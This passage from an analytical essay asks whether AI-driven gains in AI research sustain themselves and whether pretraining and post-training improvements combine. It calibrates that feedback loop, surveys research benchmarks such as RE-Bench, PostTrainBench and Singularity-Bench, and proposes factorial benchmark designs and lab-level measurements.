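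METR finds this puzzling, given how often AI companies announce algorithms that their models have improved. It suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, or that the problems may suit language models better. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, which seems especially likely for discoveries about training. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model will help with frontier AI development, so the public record may understate what its staff can do with internal models.

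The speedrun shows how hard it can be to identify an acceleration. Contestants made little progress from January to August 2025 and steady progress from September. METR thinks some contestants may have used AI in late 2025 without saying so. But the earlier pause makes the later pace look like an acceleration, and a pause may have had the same effect with OpenAI's loss.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

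Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory's staff and compute stopped growing. Their calibration treats the laboratory as a whole and multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research productivity per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The authors assume that both roughly triple each year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. They estimate how much the ECI rises with effective compute from Epoch AI's data on training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. This gives 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, or about 7 points each time effective compute triples.

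Each point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. In other words, when algorithms become three times as efficient, the resulting models must make research at least three times as productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, which is ln(4) divided by the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency makes research only 1.9 times as productive, so the feedback has a strength of 0.56, below the required 1.

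Even 0.56 may be too high, because the fourfold gain covers people's tasks and leaves out compute. Greenblatt's rule converts that gain into a 2.1-fold gain in research, or about 5 per cent a point. But later points may be worth more than earlier ones, because the 16-point average begins in February 2025, when coding agents were new and nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineers.

Cotra's report of a twelvefold gain allows a crude check on whether the return is rising. Going from 4x to 12x is another threefold gain, which would meet the threshold if it came from an improvement of about 7 points. Anthropic's models gained about 18 points between the two reports, based on the trend of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart. That is a return of 6 per cent a point, so these figures don't show the feedback getting stronger. But they are informal, and the result would change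 if staff meant something slightly different by "12x".

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues base the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency on a study of pretraining, but they also list estimates for the whole process of building a model:

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
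| 3x | Pretraining | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5x | All stages | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10x | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough to sustain the acceleration. The answer therefore depends on how much the other stages add to pretraining, which nobody has measured well. Faster growth in research effort would raise the required gain. If the spread of coding agents means that effort now grows ninefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return falls to 0.5 and the required gain rises to 31 per cent.

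The calibration can't show which stages are responsible, because it combines all research into one quantity and all algorithms into another. It also assumes that the links will stay as strong as they are now. But in the authors' model of separate sub-algorithms, the link from research to capability can weaken when AI improves only some of the sub-algorithms.

### Why the total can't show which gains combined

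Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 15 ECI points a year and now gain 30, after AI sped up both pretraining and post-training. Many combinations would produce the same total:

| How the gains combine | Points added by faster pretraining alone | Points added by faster post-training alone | Further change when both are faster | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other | 5 | 5 | +5 | 30 |
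| They are independent | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 30 |
| They overlap | 10 | 10 | −5 | 30 |
| Only pretraining matters | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The laboratory observes only the last column, but the difference between the rows would matter as soon as one of the speedups ended. If post-training returned to its old pace, the laboratory would gain 20 points a year in the top row and 30 in the bottom row.

More compute could also produce part of the increase. By Greenblatt's rule, tripling a laboratory's compute multiplies its research input by about 1.6, even if AI doesn't help its researchers. Adding a new training stage can have a similar effect, as reinforcement learning seems to have done in 2024. Measuring the total more precisely would not separate these causes.

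Figures for each stage would help, and Anthropic has some of them. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the data it saw there, including measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, and the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Anthropic removed much of this from the public version to avoid helping its competitors. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to synthesise it.

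## How could a benchmark test whether gains combine?

A laboratory's overall progress has many causes, but a benchmark can change one stage at a time and compare the results. Benchmarks already measure agents on many parts of AI research. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended engineering problems. Its scores reflect how good a solution is, not just whether it works, according to *RE-Bench*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota. MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, and PaperBench has agents replicate published papers. AI companies also report research tasks in the system cards that accompany new models. The broadest of these tests, *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), sets agents six tasks, from pretraining a model to managing the chips that run it.

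| Test | Stage or type of work | Budget or cost | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Research engineering | Up to 8 hours | Experts on the same problems |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | About $5,500 for all 75 contests | Contest entrants |
| PaperBench | Replicating research | About $400 per paper | Researchers with varying amounts of time |
| System cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Optimisation and debugging | Varies by task | People with 8 to 40 hours, for optimisation |
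| NanoGPT speedrun | Pretraining | No fixed limit | Human records |
| PostTrainBench | Post-training | 10 hours on one chip | Developers' official models |
| Singularity-Bench | Pretraining, mid-training, post-training, inference, agent software and chip management | 4 to 12 hours per task on 1 to 16 chips | Systems built by people |

In Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the system cards, models generally beat people at optimisation but solve few of the complex debugging problems. On Singularity-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. The other ten agents averaged 0.60 on an index where 1 is the human level.

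Other tests cover a narrower part of the work. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, asked agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects, and the best system closed less than a fifth of the distance to the optimum. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents on choosing training data for a model that works with images and text. The agents matched strong published methods within ten attempts, but mostly adjusted one kind of method instead of trying new ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that few benchmarks cover generating research ideas or deciding which to pursue.

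### Why separate scores aren't enough

High scores on separate tests don't show that the improvements work together. The data-curation benchmark, for example, keeps the training recipe fixed, so it can't show whether the better data would still help with a better recipe.

Singularity-Bench covers more stages, but its tasks don't build on one another. Agents pretrain a model from scratch in one task, mid-train Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in another and post-train the much larger GLM-4.7-Flash in a third, so a change to pretraining never affects the post-training task. Burtsev similarly criticizes research benchmarks in general for measuring parts of the feedback loop but not how much a better AI researcher speeds up the development of the next model.

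The tests also use different units, such as the share of coding problems solved and the simulated income from running a model. Singularity-Bench divides each agent's result by the human result and averages the six ratios, which gives 1.25 for Opus 5.5. Multiplying the ratios gives 3.3. Because the units differ, neither number is a speedup of AI development.

The size of the gain on a single task can depend heavily on how it is measured. In pretraining, Opus 5.5 reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the human recipe, which the benchmark scores as a ratio of 1.11. But Opus 5.5's final training run used about half as many calculations as the human recipe, and its speedup was more than 2x when measured by the compute needed to match the human result.

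### Comparing four pipelines

A factorial test, which tries improvements separately and together, would avoid both problems. Akter and colleagues ran one with pretraining and fine-tuning data that people had chosen. The version below, which uses changes made by agents, is a proposal rather than a published benchmark:

1. Build a small pipeline that turns raw text into a working assistant.
2. Have an agent improve the pretraining recipe while the post-training recipe stays the same. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original base model and have it improve only the post-training recipe.
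3. Freeze both sets of changes and train four pipelines: the original, one with the pretraining changes, one with the post-training changes, and one with both.
4. Give all four the same total compute and test the finished models on questions that the agents have never seen. Repeat this with several amounts of compute to estimate how much each pipeline needs to reach a fixed score.

Suppose the original pipeline needs 100 chip-hours (also called GPU-hours) to reach that score, and either set of changes cuts this to 80. Each has a separate speedup of 1.25, and multiplying them gives 1.56. The interaction ratio then depends on how long the combined pipeline takes:

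| Chip-hours with both changes | Combined speedup | Interaction ratio | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.39 | 0.89 | The gains partly overlap |
| 64 | 1.56 | 1 | The gains multiply |
| 60 | 1.67 | 1.07 | The hours saved add up |
| 55 | 1.82 | 1.16 | The changes help each other |

In the 60-hour row, the ratio is above 1 only because the savings add up, as in the 100-day project. Neither change makes the other more effective. A benchmark should therefore report the hours for each stage as well as the total.

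The combined pipeline could also do badly just because its settings are poorly matched. An agent that tuned post-training on the old base model may have chosen a learning rate that is too high for the new one. A benchmark could check for this by running the combination twice, first with both sets of changes frozen and then after an agent has had a few hours to adjust them. If the result improves from 72 hours to 64, the apparent overlap was mostly due to poor tuning. The original pipeline and the two pipelines with only one set of changes should get the same extra hours of tuning, or the comparison would favour the combination.

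Some pipelines may never reach the target score. On Singularity-Bench, six of the 11 agents scored zero when they had to build software to run a large model. A failed stage has no meaningful speedup, so the benchmark would have to report the failure rate separately. It could also replace the failed stage with the original version, as a laboratory would.

### Evaluation as a third factor

Agents rely heavily on evaluation while they work. The post-training attempts that Lim and colleagues studied averaged 13.8 evaluations and 3.8 training runs.

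The proposed benchmark could include evaluation by adding a third agent that improves the tests used during development. The final tests would stay unchanged and hidden. The researchers would have to repeat the searches for pretraining and post-training changes with the new development tests, because better tests can't improve choices the agents have already made.

| Development tests | No changes | Pretraining changes | Post-training changes | Both | Interaction ratio |
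|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours | 72 hours | 0.89 |
| Improved | 100 hours | 75 hours | 75 hours | 56 hours | 1 |

In these invented results, better evaluation gives no speedup on its own, because the original pipeline has no new changes to choose between. When both agents are used, it raises the combined speedup from 1.39 to 1.79, a benefit that testing evaluation alone would miss. The separate speedups of 1, 1.25 and 1.25 multiply to only 1.56, so the ratio for all three improvements is 1.14.

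The agents' budgets should include the time they spend on evaluation. Otherwise, very slow and thorough tests would look free.

### How many runs would it take?

The interaction ratio depends on four measurements, so their errors add up. If each has an independent error of about 5 per cent, the ratio has an error of about 10 per cent. A measured ratio of 0.89 could then easily come from a true value between 0.73 and 1.08. Training each pipeline six times would narrow that range to about 0.82 to 0.96, which would be enough to conclude that the gains overlap.

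That would take 24 training runs and about 2,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,000 to $6,000 at the H100 rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume. Adding evaluation would raise the total to about 3,200 chip-hours. Training at several scales to find the compute needed for a fixed score might triple either chip-hour total, but a university could still afford it.

The final tests also need enough questions. On Singularity-Bench's post-training task, Opus 5.5's model and the human-built system's model each solved 18 coding problems that the other missed. With that much disagreement across 173 problems, the gap between their scores would have to be about 7 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

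A control that goes through every step of training without learning anything new would also help. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), an agent tried to improve a model's coding by creating training data. The trained model's scores rose from 8 to 21 per cent, which would have looked like steady progress if the original model's score of 33 per cent had not been known. The agent then trained the model on a single tiny example, which should have changed almost nothing, but the score was still only 22 per cent. Something in the process may have damaged the model, though the test had only 100 problems and chance could explain part of the gap.

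Repeating the training runs doesn't show how much the agents' work varies from one attempt to the next. In single runs at each level of reasoning effort, the software Opus 5.5 wrote for running a large model earned a simulated $11.07 per chip-hour at medium effort, $7.31 at high effort and $11.52 at maximum effort, so more effort didn't reliably produce better software. Zhou and colleagues trace the differences to design choices and to how long each run kept working.

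As on PostTrainBench, the effect of the agent's software depended on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.70 overall with OpenAI's Codex and 0.49 with Claude Code, while GLM 5.3 did much better with Claude Code. Requiring agents to delegate work raised Opus 5.5's income from $7.31 to $10.32 but lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus 5.5 gave many of its helpers access to chips, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol kept the chips to itself and assigned its helpers small patches.

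An interaction ratio from one pair of searches would therefore apply only to the two sets of changes those searches found. To learn whether agents' improvements usually combine, researchers would have to repeat the searches with several agents. The repeated searches would probably cost more than the final training runs. Testing one agent on all six Singularity-Bench tasks takes about 350 hours on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, plus up to $425 in agent fees.

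Running such a test on very small models would save money but could make the result useless. After mid-training and reinforcement learning, every model on Singularity-Bench scored at or below chance on graduate-level science questions. Scores like these can't be used to measure how two improvements combine, so the test should use questions on which the original pipeline scores well above chance but still has room to improve.

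### Moving a recipe between base models

A cheaper design would apply a post-training recipe developed for one base model to a different base model. Researchers have already published parts of this design. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares two versions of a model with about 2 billion parameters, one with extra mid-training on examples of agents at work. Both then received matching post-training. The extra mid-training raised the finished model's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, from 31.1 to 33.9. Across six agent benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 14.4 per cent, close to the 13.7 per cent gain on a test of the base model.

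Almost all of the gain seems to have remained after post-training, but the two percentages come from different tests, so the match could be a coincidence. The comparison also covers only one post-training recipe, so it can't show whether a better recipe would have made the extra mid-training more or less useful.

Singularity-Bench's mid-training task has the same structure, and the effects measured were much larger. After an agent finishes mid-training a model, the benchmark gives the model a fixed five-hour course of reinforcement learning, then scores it on maths, coding and science.

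| Mid-training before the same reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Equal shares of all 15 datasets | 11.7% |
| Published human recipe | 17.5% |
| Opus 5.5's recipe | 31.9% |

Four agents' mid-training made the final model worse than no mid-training, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Some of their models imitated long chains of reasoning but didn't learn to finish within the length limit. Opus 5.5 trained its model on complete, correct solutions in the format that the graders expected. The fixed reinforcement learning stage mostly taught models how to format their answers, so mid-training largely determined the scores. Stronger reinforcement learning might have narrowed or widened the differences.

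To complete the design, a benchmark would test two post-training recipes, one old and one new, on each of two base models that differ only in an agent's pretraining changes. Suppose post-training with the old recipe takes 20 hours on either model, and the new recipe cuts this to 10 hours on the old model but only to 14 on the new one. If a little retuning brings the 14 hours down to 10, the recipe still works and the laboratory only has to allow for the retuning. If nothing brings the time below 14 hours, the two improvements probably overlap.

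Researchers could run a rough version of this test with PostTrainBench, which would be a new use of the benchmark. They could take the code that an agent wrote for each of the four base models and run it on the other three, making 12 transfers per skill. At up to $30 per run, this would cost at most $360 per skill. But the four models differ in size, developer and training data, so researchers couldn't tell which difference caused a transfer to fail.

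### One budget for the whole pipeline

A laboratory has to decide how to divide its compute between stages, and the other designs leave out this choice. A whole-pipeline test would give an agent raw text, a fixed number of chip-hours and a final score to maximise. The agent could use more of the compute for pretraining or save it for reinforcement learning, and its own experiments would count towards the chip-hour limit.

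Part of this design already exists for post-training. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), agents had 20 hours on one chip to find and generate data, train a model and evaluate their attempts. Everything except the final evaluation counted toward the limit. But the agents started from an existing base model, so they couldn't choose how to split their time between pretraining and post-training.

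Karpathy's nanochat would be a good base for the full version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as covering every stage from input text to a chat assistant. Nanochat pretrains a model on about 6 billion tokens, then fine-tunes it on 460,000 conversations, knowledge questions and school maths. A single setting controls the number of layers and adjusts the rest of the model to match, so a test would be easy to repeat at several sizes.

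So far, though, the published nanochat contests and experiments concentrate on pretraining. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* measures the time needed to train a base model to the level of GPT-2. In early 2026, one entry cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.91 by using a slightly larger model and lower numerical precision. The new model predicted text better but scored slightly lower on the ability tests, so even in pretraining, what counts as progress depends on the measure. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) also tests an AI researcher on nanochat, with five minutes per experiment and a score based only on predicting text.

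Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) tests autonomous research into building language models and compares the results with published, human and AI-produced work. Singularity-Bench remains a set of separate tasks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is smaller than a real development cycle and invite AI companies to extend it to the full cycle.

One possible extension would measure how long nanochat takes to produce an assistant that reaches a target score on new questions. Three groups of agents would each get the same research budget. One group could change only pretraining, another only post-training, and the third could change anything. If nanochat originally took 100 hours, the first two groups each cut that to 80, and the third cut it to 70, the interaction ratio would be 0.91.

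That result would include the effect of competition for research time, since the last group has to split its budget between two stages. Giving another group twice the budget would separate this effect from any interaction between the improvements themselves. If these agents reached the target in 64 hours, that would mean the improvements multiply and the shortage of research time explains the lower ratio.

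### What laboratories could measure

AI companies can study these questions at full scale, and some of the necessary data would come from ordinary record-keeping. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and what effects this has. Four of them would help most with composability:

- the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance
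- the productivity gains that staff report, broken down by team
- how researchers divide their time between activities
- how the company divides its compute between pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments and running AI agents

Records of how researchers spend their time and how companies divide their compute would supply the shares used in Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to sort researchers' activities automatically, though this raises privacy concerns. They also expect companies to treat their division of compute as highly sensitive, and suggest that governments could collect the figures confidentially and publish industry totals.

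Such records can still mislead. Chan and colleagues note that automating the last human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. Falling compute requirements could also have several causes, including better data and larger training runs.

Anthropic has begun to report some information of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists the company's figures on staff productivity, AI's role in development, oversight of AI agents and the resources used.

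Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for more direct evidence of what drives progress, including figures for training compute since 2024, with post-training included, and for spending on staff, data, experiments and research agents. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI models for research. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces, and how progress on real training problems depends on spending on people, agents or both together. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales would help show which gains grow with model size.

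Their proposed experiment, which randomly assigns labour and compute, would be cheaper if AI agents replaced some of the human labour. Their survey for managers is structured like a factorial test. It asks how much progress they would expect with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with twice as much of both. If managers answer 1.3, 1.4 and 2 times as much, the interaction ratio is 2/(1.3 × 1.4), or 1.10. A company could ask the same three questions about faster pretraining and faster post-training, although the answers would be opinions rather than measurements.

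A company could also go beyond these published proposals and measure this with models it has already trained. It has last year's base model with last year's post-training, and this year's base model with this year's post-training. It could apply each post-training recipe to the other base model and test all four versions on the same new questions. This would require no new pretraining, which took most of the compute in Olmo 3's final runs.

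OpenAI could fill the gap in Kaplan's comparison in this way, by giving GPT-4.5's base model the reasoning training that it used for o3.
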